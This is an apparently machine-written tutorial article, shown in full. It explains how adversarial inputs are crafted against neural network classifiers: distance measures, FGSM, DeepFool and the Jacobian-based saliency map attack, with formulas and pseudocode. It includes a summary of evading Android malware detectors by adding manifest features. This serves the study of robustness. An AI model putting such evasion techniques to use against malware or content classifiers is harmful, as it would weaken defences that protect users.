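# Crafting Adversarial Samples from a Network's Input Sensitivity, and the Number of Changed Features as a Measure of Robustness

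## Adversarial samples and ways to count a change

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network misclassify it. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten digit with a few added speckles, which the network classifies as a different digit although a person still reads the original. Many authors call this an "adversarial example".

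Many methods for building adversarial samples repeat two steps. The attacker estimates how strongly each part of the input influences the network's output, then uses the estimates to choose which parts to change. At the end, the attacker can count how many of the input's pixels were changed. Researchers have also used this count to measure the network's robustness, reasoning that a network is robust if an attacker has to change a lot. This reasoning needs care because the count depends on the attack as well as the network.

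Adversarial samples are older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites 2004 work on getting messages past linear spam filters. It dates the modern methods to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, began to search for such inputs by gradient optimisation. NIST calls all attacks of this kind evasion attacks, meaning that the attacker changes only the inputs to a trained model and does not interfere with its training.

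### A classifier as a function

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. Each number in the list is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, or a 1 or 0 for whether an app asks to use the camera. Write $x$ for an input with $n$ features and $F$ for the network. In a typical network each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

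$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's label for the input, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability.

Much of the research uses two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has 784 features, with values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 features if each colour value is counted separately, which not everyone does. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *$\sigma$-zero*, name these two and ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, as the most popular datasets for testing robustness.

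Training and attacking use nearly the same calculus. Take a single logit, $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. Its derivative with respect to the first weight is $x_1$, which training uses to adjust that weight. Its derivative with respect to the first feature is 3, so raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.3. An attacker uses this second kind of derivative, the gradient with respect to the input. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, presents the two tasks side by side. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss (a number measuring how wrong the output is) on given inputs, while an attack holds $\theta$ fixed and looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ of the input that maximises the loss. The input gradient is the same everywhere in a linear model, but in a deep network it varies with the input, so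 many attacks recompute it each time they change a feature.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Papernot and colleagues separate four goals:

- **Confidence reduction:** the label may stay the same, but the probability behind it drops.
- **Misclassification:** any wrong label will do.
- **Targeted misclassification:** the attacker wants one particular label and may feed in anything at all to get it. Speckle that the network calls a 7 would count.
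- **Source/target misclassification:** the attacker starts from a particular input, say an image of a 0, and has to make the network call that image a 7. Here 0 is the source class and 7 the target class.

Later authors mostly merge the last two. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the term "targeted adversarial examples" and assume that the attack starts from a valid input. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, distinguish targeted from non-targeted attacks, but note that the two are the same when there are only two classes, because only one wrong answer is possible. With ten classes, the choice of target can matter a lot, so Carlini and Wagner report results for each of their attacks with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

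The attacker also needs information about the network. Carlini and Wagner use "white-box access" to mean having the complete network, including its architecture and all its parameters, which is enough to compute the input gradient exactly. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced, needs this access but not the training data. NIST counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge, so it calls an attacker who has the weights but not the data "gray-box". A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers.

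Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker. NIST studies white-box attacks mainly because they test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner say the assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute on its outputs, craft adversarial samples against the substitute, and use them against the original.

### Three distances

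Three measures are widely used to define a slight alteration. Each compares an input $x$ with its altered version $x'$ feature by feature.

The L0 distance is the number of features that differ. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ distance (L-infinity) is the largest difference in any single feature. Most authors call L0 a norm, although strictly it isn't one, because doubling every change should double a norm but leaves the count unchanged.

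Suppose an input has four features, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and an attacker raises the second by 0.3 and lowers the fourth by 0.4. Two features differ, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$, and the L∞ distance is 0.4. A second attacker moves all four features by 0.1 each:

| Altered input | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
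| (0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first change is smaller by L0 but much larger by the other two measures. Papers often give the L0 distance as a percentage of all features and call it distortion. The distortion here is 50% for the first change and 100% for the second. A distortion of 1% is about 8 features on MNIST and about 31 on CIFAR-10.

The choice of distance also affects the attack. Mądry and colleagues work through the simplest case, a linear score $w \cdot x$ and an attacker who may move each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker does best by moving every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the model has 784 features with weights of size 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the shift is 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9, from changes that would be hard to see.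 An attacker limited by the number of features changed would have to move 40 of them across their entire range to get the same shift. So how easily a model is fooled can depend on how the change is measured.

### The smallest change that works

With a distance in hand, the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. For an input $x$ and a target class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

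The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network output the target class while keeping every feature within its legal range. If any wrong class will do, the condition on the output becomes $C(x+\delta) \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label. An input that the network already gets wrong then needs no change. A network with 80% accuracy therefore has a distance of zero on a fifth of its inputs before any attack, and these zeros lower the average distance.

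A minimisation problem is convex, roughly, when it is shaped like a single bowl, so that a search that always goes downhill reaches the bottom wherever it starts. The problem has this shape for a linear classifier and the L2 distance, because the inputs in each class form a region with flat sides and no dents. A deep network stacks non-linear layers, so the region for class $t$ may be bent or in several pieces. A downhill search can then stop at one part of the boundary even though another part is closer. Papernot and colleagues give this non-linearity and non-convexity as the reason for not solving the problem directly.

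A gradient attack can miss the best solution, and experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice. Mądry and colleagues describe experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which researchers restarted a gradient attack from many random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that the result depends less on the starting point than the theory allows. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a much better solution could still exist where the search never finds it. The experiments also measured how high the loss would go for a fixed size of change, rather than how small a change would be enough to fool the network.

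Counting features makes the problem harder still. A changed feature adds 1 to the L0 distance whether it moved by 0.01 or by 0.9, so the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. An attack must instead choose which subset of features to change, and there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to pick ten pixels out of 784, even before deciding how to change them. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the minimum is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable in general as the number of features grows. Practical attacks approximate the minimum, so the number of changes they report is sufficient but may not be the fewest possible.

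Szegedy and colleagues worked with the L2 distance and got around the difficult condition by turning it into a penalty. As Carlini and Wagner describe the method, it minimises

$$c \cdot \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}(x', t)$$

with every feature of $x'$ held between 0 and 1. The second term falls as the network comes to favour the target class. A large $c$ keeps $x'$ close to the original but may leave the label as it was, and a small $c$ lets $x'$ wander. The attacker solves the problem for one value of $c$ after another, looking for the one that gives the closest successful sample. The solver is L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that keeps a short memory of recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and the attack has taken its name.

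*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the much quicker fast gradient sign method, summarizes the earlier L-BFGS results. The L-BFGS search reliably found adversarial samples. On some datasets, including ImageNet, people could not tell these samples from the originals. The same sample often fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training data. These results do not show how few features an attacker needs to change. Minimizing squared distance does not specifically favor leaving pixels exactly as they were, and a sample can score well by changing nearly all of them a little.

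### Why an attacker might count features

The clearest reason to count changed features comes from outside image recognition. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked networks they had trained to detect malicious Android apps. They described each app by 545,333 yes/no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, calls a certain system function, or contacts a certain address. A malware author can't change such a feature slightly, only switch it from 0 to 1, so the L∞ distance is 1 whether the author adds one feature or a thousand. The number of features added is therefore the more informative measure.

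Any change to an app's features, even an addition, could stop it from working. Grosse and colleagues therefore only added features, and only those they could add with a line in the app's manifest (the file that declares its components and permissions). They allowed at most 20 additions per app, while malicious apps had 62 features on average. Most of their networks then misclassified as benign roughly 60 to 80% of the malware they had previously caught, with an average of about 11 to 15 additions, although for one architecture the figure was only 35%.

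The case for counting changed features is weaker for images, and is strongest there when an attacker controls only part of the scene. NIST describes researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, which drastically change the area they cover and leave the rest alone. Even then the L0 distance is a rough fit, because it doesn't measure whether the changed pixels are close together. Cinà and colleagues instead count changed features for diagnosis, because the few features that are enough to flip a decision show which parts of the input it depends on.

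The count is a poor measure of how visible a change is. When Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three distances, their L2 samples on MNIST were almost all indistinguishable from the originals, while the L0 samples had marks that anyone could see. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, object that L0 counts a change too faint to notice the same as one from black to white. They would rather measure how far a perturbation concentrates in a few pixels, and they complain that researchers often settle on a norm by default. That default has seldom been L0. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, observe that most work has used L∞ and L2, and that closeness under any of these norms is not the same as looking alike. Duhme and colleagues' objection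 applies to pixel intensities but not to the Android features, where a faint change is impossible.

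## The two steps: estimating sensitivity, then selecting the perturbation

By 2015 researchers had two fast ways to craft adversarial samples from a network's derivatives. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly, while JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) treated both as versions of one procedure to compare their strengths and weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, repeats their description closely and extends it to any supervised learning algorithm.

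### The loop

The attacker starts with an input, say a handwritten 1, and a target class, say 4. In the first step, direction sensitivity estimation, the attacker uses the current input and the network's parameters to calculate how strongly each feature influences a change of class. This produces at least one number per feature.

The second step is perturbation selection. The attacker uses the sensitivity estimates and a definition of a small change to decide which features to alter, in which direction and by how much. The attacker adds the resulting perturbation $\delta$ to the image and runs the network again. If the network outputs 4, the attack is over. Otherwise, the attacker repeats both steps on the altered image.

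Each round selects a small change, but nothing in the loop keeps their total small. Papernot and colleagues want the total to be at least approximately minimal, since anyone can fool a network with a large enough perturbation. In practice, the attacker also needs a limit on the total change or the number of rounds to know when to give up.

There are several ways to estimate sensitivity. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the training loss, which has one number per feature. JSMA uses the Jacobian, also called the forward derivative, which contains the derivative of every class output with respect to every feature. For an MNIST image, that is 7,840 numbers. Papernot and colleagues also mention a measure of how far the whole set of output probabilities shifts, although its inventors used it to train networks and reported no attacks.

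The loss gradient and the Jacobian are closely related. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. As Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, show, its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j (F(x)_j - y_j)\,\nabla_x Z(x)_j$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. If the network gives the label a probability near 1, all the weights are near zero, and so is the loss gradient, even if the logits are easy to change. Because the loss gradient is a sum over classes, a feature that raises the score for 4 and one that lowers the score for 1 can have the same loss gradient, and an attacker needs the separate rows to tell them apart.

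### How the distance decides the selection

Suppose the attacker has chosen a score to raise. In an untargeted attack this could be the loss on the correct label, and in a targeted attack the target's logit minus the current class's logit. Let $g$ be the gradient of that score at the current input. For a small perturbation, the score rises by about

$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker now needs the $\delta$ that makes this sum as large as the budget allows. Lyu and colleagues solve this problem for a family of distances with one formula, but the common cases are easy to derive separately.

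Under an L∞ budget, the best step is the same as for the linear score in the previous section, with $g$ in place of the weights. Every feature moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that helps, so $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$. Even features with weak gradients move this far, because leaving one unchanged would not allow the others to move further.

Under an L2 budget, the features share a single limit, $\varepsilon$, on the length of the perturbation $\delta$. The product $g \cdot \delta$ equals the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when the two vectors point the same way and $\delta$ uses the full budget. The best step is therefore the scaled gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, with a gain of $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$.

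Under an L0 budget, the attacker may change $k$ features by any amount. If feature values are unbounded, there is no best perturbation, because moving one feature far enough could produce any gain. If values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker should move each chosen feature to 1 if its gradient $g_i$ is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The feature then moves a distance $r_i$, which is $1 - x_i$ in the first case and $x_i$ in the second. Changing feature $i$ therefore gains $|g_i|\,r_i$, so the attacker should choose the $k$ features with the largest products.

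Take an input of (0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5) and a gradient of (3, −2, 0.5, 0.1):

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Room left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 upwards | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 downwards | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 upwards | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 upwards | 0.05 |

An attacker who may change only one feature should choose feature 2, although feature 1 has the larger gradient. If the score has to rise by 0.95 to change the label, changing feature 2 alone is enough, but changing feature 1 alone isn't. An attacker who ranked features only by gradient would therefore report two changes when one is enough. Carlini and Wagner use a related product, gradient times actual change, to discard pixels in their L0 attack. When they ranked pixels by the change alone, the L0 distance was 1.5 times higher.

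Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best step moves the feature with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then continues with the next largest until the budget runs out. Without the range limit, the attacker should use the whole budget on the first feature, but Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box* that a pixel often lacks the room for this. For random pixel values and a budget of 12, a common choice on CIFAR-10, they calculate that the best step changes more than 24 features on average. Room affects how many features the attacker changes, but the gradient alone decides their order because L1 counts each unit of movement. Room also affects the order under L0, which counts a changed feature once no matter how far it moves.

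The same gradient and input thus lead to four different perturbations:

| Budget | Best step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.56 |
| L2 of 0.2 | (0.16, −0.11, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.73 |
| L1 of 0.5 | (0.3, −0.2, 0, 0) | 1.3 |
| L0 of 1 | (0, −0.5, 0, 0) | 1.0 |

All of these gains assume that the gradient stays constant as the input changes, which is reasonable for small L∞ and L2 budgets. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the scaled gradient fall short of the best possible step by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the budget cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter. An attacker limited by the number of changed features has no such guarantee, because even a budget of one feature lets that feature move across its whole range. In the example, the gradient of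 −2 holds only at the starting value of 0.5. This is a good reason to change few features at a time and estimate the gradient again after each change.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method is the L∞ step, taken once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The attacker computes the gradient once and keeps only its signs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives this step by treating the loss as linear. The result is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, where no other perturbation within the limit $\varepsilon$ increases the loss more. One such model told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which the attack raised to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The method also worked on deep networks, which are not linear. With the same $\varepsilon$, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits,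 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The attack depends on the gradient's signs. If the attacker moved every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the products $g_i \delta_i$ would largely cancel. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on digits with such random noise added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the fast gradient sign samples.

To aim at a target class, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target's loss. Carlini and Wagner tested this version on MNIST, searching for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked on each image. It succeeded on 42% of images with a random target and on none with the hardest target. Taking many small sign steps and recomputing the gradient each time succeeded on every image in both cases. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents the fast gradient sign method as a single step of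 a longer maximisation. The repeated form is projected gradient descent, in which the attacker brings the image back inside the budget after each step. Papernot and colleagues say only that the attacker repeats the two steps "if necessary", but most of the successes in Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks required repetition.

They also write, mistakenly, that changing all features by a small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign "effectively minimizes the Euclidian distance" between the original and the adversarial sample. In the example above, the sign step has an L2 length of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.2$ and gains 0.56. A scaled-gradient step of the same length gains 0.73, and one of length 0.16 would be enough to gain 0.56. A sign step over $n$ features has an L2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, the greatest possible if no feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. On MNIST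 with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ this is 0.25 × 28 = 7, before any clipping to the legal range. The sign step suits the L∞ distance, as Goodfellow and his co-authors intended.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approached the problem from the other side. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss as far as possible, they looked for the shortest step across the boundary between two classes. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ that decides by the sign of $f$, the shortest route runs straight along $w$:

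$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

This step has length $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. For a network, the attacker replaces $w$ with the gradient at the current input, takes the step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The steps can end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2% to push the input across.

With more than two classes, the attacker estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class by dividing the current class's lead over that rival by the length of the lead's gradient. Suppose the current class leads one rival by 2 with a gradient of length 4, and another by 1 with a gradient of length 1. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 1, so the attacker moves toward the first rival, even though its score is further behind. DeepFool is therefore untargeted and picks its class along the way. It follows the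 two steps by estimating the gradients of the class scores, then selecting the perturbation that reaches the nearest estimated boundary.

To use DeepFool with another distance, the attacker changes only the formulas for selection. The L∞ version moves every feature by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, as the fast gradient sign method does, but the attacker calculates $\varepsilon$ from the lead. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive both attacks from the problem of finding a perturbation that stays within a budget and changes the class of the linearised network. If the budget is too small for any perturbation to do both, the attacker can keep to the budget, which gives the fast gradient sign method, or exceed it to change the class, which gives one step of DeepFool.

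Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method on four networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign perturbations were about 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's when measured by L2, but only about 2 to 3 times as large when measured by L∞ against the matching version of DeepFool. So part of DeepFool's apparent advantage came from using L2, which does not suit the sign method. Another part probably came from using one $\varepsilon$ for a whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, when many images would have needed less.

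### Attacks that fit badly

Some attacks use gradients without ever selecting a perturbation in a separate step. The L-BFGS attack minimises $c\|\delta\|_2^2 + \text{loss}(x+\delta, t)$, and the gradient of this sum with respect to $\delta$ is

$$2c\,\delta + \nabla_x \text{loss}(x+\delta, t)$$

At each update, the second term moves a feature in whichever direction helps the target class, while the first pulls it back towards its original value. A feature can move early in the search and return later. When the search settles, the two terms cancel for every feature that isn't at the end of its range:

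$$\delta = -\frac{1}{2c}\,\nabla_x \text{loss}(x+\delta, t)$$

This is a scaled gradient, with the same shape as the best L2 step. But the gradient is taken at the finished adversarial sample, so the attacker cannot know it beforehand. The distance still determines the shape of the perturbation, although the attacker no longer estimates sensitivity before selecting the perturbation. The same is true of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which also minimises a distance plus a penalty.

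Attacks without gradients vary more in how well they fit the two steps. An attacker who can see the output probabilities can raise one feature slightly, run the network again and divide the change in output by the change in the feature. Doing this for every pixel of an MNIST image takes 785 runs, including one for the original, and changes only how the attacker estimates sensitivity. Random search is harder to fit in, because the attacker makes a change first and keeps it only if it helps. *Adversarial Examples – A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes an attack that applies random rotations and shifts to an image and keeps the version on which the network does worst. The attacker doesn't estimate the sensitivity of any pixel or select pixels to change, since a rotation moves nearly all of them together. If each trial counted as a sensitivity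 estimate, every attack that uses the network's output would fit the framework, so fitting it would tell us very little about an attack.

Even among gradient attacks, the category is loosely defined. Serban and his co-authors separate attacks that exploit sensitive features from attacks that search by optimisation. They put the fast gradient sign method and JSMA in the first group and DeepFool in the second, although DeepFool follows the two steps as closely as JSMA does. They also put projected gradient descent and the earlier basic iterative method in different groups, even though both repeat the sign step under an L∞ limit.

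### What the framework explains

The framework is most useful for tracing a property of an adversarial sample to the step that produced it. From the same gradient, an attacker can change all 784 pixels of a digit or only one, depending on the selection rule. A count of changed features is therefore informative only if the rule was meant to keep that count low. Even then, the count depends on the size of each change. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes this trade-off for JSMA, where changing each selected feature more means that fewer features have to change.

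The framework is much less useful for explaining which attacks work well. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks under the same limit on computation. It scored each from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the attack always matched the smallest perturbation that any of them found. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ distance, the best attack, an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, scored 98. The fast gradient sign method scored 63 and DeepFool 47, although all three follow the same two steps. DeepFool had done better than the fast gradient sign method in the 2015 result. The order may have changed because *AttackBench* this time searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked, and four of its five networks had defences.

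Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step size, and that none keeps the step size fixed. "Perturbation selection" names these choices without specifying how to make them. Small details of the code also mattered. With the L1 distance, one adaptive attack scored 91 in its original implementation and about 26 in a software library. The library's version started over from five random points instead of one, so it reached its computation limit before it could try smaller perturbation budgets.

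## How the Jacobian-based saliency map attack picks features

JSMA applies the two-step loop to the L0 distance. In each round, the attacker computes the Jacobian, uses it to score pairs of features, and changes the highest-scoring pair. Papernot and colleagues introduce the idea with a network small enough to plot.

### A network with two inputs

The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, passes them through two hidden neurons and returns one number. Papernot and colleagues trained it to compute the logical AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An input in between counts as the nearer whole number, so the correct answer for (1, 0.37) is 0. The network outputs 0.11, which rounds to 0. The correct answer for (1, 0.43) is also 0, but here the network outputs 0.95. Raising the second input by 0.06 is enough to create an adversarial sample. (The paper gives the difference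 as 0.05.)

Each neuron applies the sigmoid function, $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to a weighted sum of what it receives. The slope of the sigmoid is $\phi(1-\phi)$. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of the hidden neurons, $w_{12}$ and $w_{22}$ the weights from the second input to those neurons, and $w_{31}$ and $w_{32}$ the weights from them to the output $F$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = F(1-F)\left[w_{31}\,h_1(1-h_1)\,w_{12} + w_{32}\,h_2(1-h_2)\,w_{22}\right]$$

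Each term in the brackets corresponds to one path from the second input to the output. The factor $F(1-F)$ is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, about 0.1 when the output is 0.11, and almost 0 when the output is close to 0 or 1. The derivative is therefore large only where the network switches from one answer to the other, and a plot of it over all inputs shows a narrow spike there. Between the two samples, the output rises by 0.84 over a distance of 0.06, so the average slope is 14.

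Papernot and colleagues conclude that attackers should focus on features with large derivatives, and that adversarial samples are harder to find near (1, 0) than near (1, 0.4). This holds for small changes, but JSMA moves pixels across their whole range. At (1, 0) the derivative is near zero, yet raising the second input by 0.43 still changes the classification.

The example is also a little artificial. The training samples covered only the four cases in which each input is exactly 0 or 1, so they did not determine where between those values the network should switch. It happens to switch at about 0.4 instead of 0.5.

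### The Jacobian, layer by layer

The same calculation works for a deep network. Let $H_k$ be the list of outputs of layer $k$, with $H_0 = x$, and let $W_k$, $b_k$ and $f_k$ be the layer's weights, constants and non-linear function. The derivative of a layer with respect to feature $i$ follows from the derivative of the layer before it:

$$\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial x_i} = f_k'\left(W_k H_{k-1} + b_k\right) \odot \left(W_k\,\frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

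The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying neuron by neuron. The calculation starts at the input, where the derivative is 1 for feature $i$ itself and 0 for every other feature. The attacker multiplies by the first layer's weights and slopes, then by the second layer's, and so on up to the logits. This gives the derivative of every logit with respect to one feature. Repeating the calculation for every feature fills the table. The softmax function needs a separate step because each probability depends on all the logits.

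Papernot and colleagues assume only that the network has no loops and that its activation functions are differentiable, which training by backpropagation requires anyway. They call the derivative "forward" because they calculate it from input to output. For an MNIST digit, this takes 784 passes, one per input feature, while working backwards takes ten, one per class output. Both methods give the same 7,840 derivatives.

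### From derivatives to scores

Researchers first used saliency maps to show which pixels of an image influenced a network's classification. An adversarial saliency map instead scores each feature by how well changing it would serve the attacker. For a target class $t$, the attacker needs two numbers per feature: the derivative of the target's output, $a_i$, and the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs, $b_i$. With $F$ as the outputs, these are

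$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

If the attacker intends to increase features, the score is

$$S^+_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition excludes features that would lower the target class's output if the attacker increased them. The second excludes features that would raise the other outputs overall, since the target has to overtake every other class to become the label. The attack ranks the remaining features by the product of the two effects.

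If the attacker intends to decrease features, every effect changes sign. Lowering a feature raises the target's output only if $a_i$ is negative, and lowers the others overall only if $b_i$ is positive:

$$S^-_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ or } b_i < 0 \\ |a_i|\,b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature must both raise the target and lower the other classes to get a high score, because the score is a product and is zero if either factor is. Papernot and colleagues say more loosely that a high score means a feature raises the target, or lowers the other classes significantly, or both. The two effects can be very unequal, since features with $(a_i, b_i)$ of (4, −1), (2, −2) and (1, −4) all score 4. According to a tutorial for CleverHans, a software library of attacks, pixels that strongly raise the target and strongly lower the other classes are rare. The highest scores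 usually go to pixels with a strong effect on the target and a moderate one on the other classes, or the reverse.

The use of a plain sum for $b_i$ is harder to defend, because it gives the same weight to a likely class and a very unlikely one. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target by 10 and the least likely class by 15. $b_i$ may be positive for this pixel, in which case the attack rejects it even though the least likely class would still be far behind. The attack can also accept a feature that raises the current class faster than the target, as long as it lowers some irrelevant class by enough.

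### Why the attack scores pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions. They therefore add up the derivatives of two pixels, $p$ and $q$, and apply the conditions to the sums. To increase pixels, the attacker looks for the pair that maximises

$$(a_p + a_q) \times |b_p + b_q| \quad \text{with} \quad a_p + a_q > 0, \quad b_p + b_q < 0$$

Their example has two pixels that each fail one condition:

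| Pixels increased | Target derivative | Sum of the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The first pixel strongly raises the target class's output but also raises the other classes very slightly. The second greatly lowers the other classes but also lowers the target a little. Together they easily meet both conditions, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

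Scoring pairs also changes the ranking of pixels that would have qualified alone. Pixels with values (4, −1) and (1, −4) score 4 each, and as a pair they score 5 × 5 = 25. Two pixels with values (2, −2) also score 4 each, but their pair scores 4 × 4 = 16. The rule favours pairs whose strengths complement each other, which suits the two kinds of pixel in the CleverHans tutorial.

The search does not detect pixels that work well only in combination. Detecting them would require measuring how one pixel's derivative changes when the other pixel changes, but the attacker measures all the derivatives at the current image, before changing either pixel. The pair rule relaxes the conditions on single pixels, but it still uses a linear estimate, which adds the two pixels' separate effects.

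### The algorithm

For handwritten digits the whole attack runs as follows:

1. Put every pixel in the search domain, the set of pixels that the attacker may still change.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
3. Score every pair in the search domain and choose the highest.
4. Add a fixed step, $\theta$, to both pixels, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Remove either pixel from the search domain if it is now at 0 or 1.
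6. Run the network on the new image. Stop if it outputs the target class, if the attack has reached its iteration limit, or if the search domain is empty. Otherwise return to the second step.

The published pseudocode has no rule for when no pair of features meets the conditions. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) end the attack when this happens.

Papernot and colleagues set $\theta$ to +1, so each chosen pixel went straight to full intensity. They had found that smaller steps increased the number of pixels changed. To lower pixels instead, they set $\theta$ to −1 and used the second map, but this succeeded less often. Wiyatno and Xu measured the effect of step size with their own variant, which can raise or lower pixels towards any wrong class. On MNIST, it changed 14.9 pixels on average with full steps. With steps of 0.1 and each pixel's change capped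 at 0.5, it changed 31.5 pixels on average, but the average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

The attacker sets the iteration limit through a maximum distortion, $\Upsilon$, given as a percentage of the 784 pixels. Since each iteration changes two pixels, the limit is

$$\text{max\_iter} = \left\lfloor \frac{784 \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

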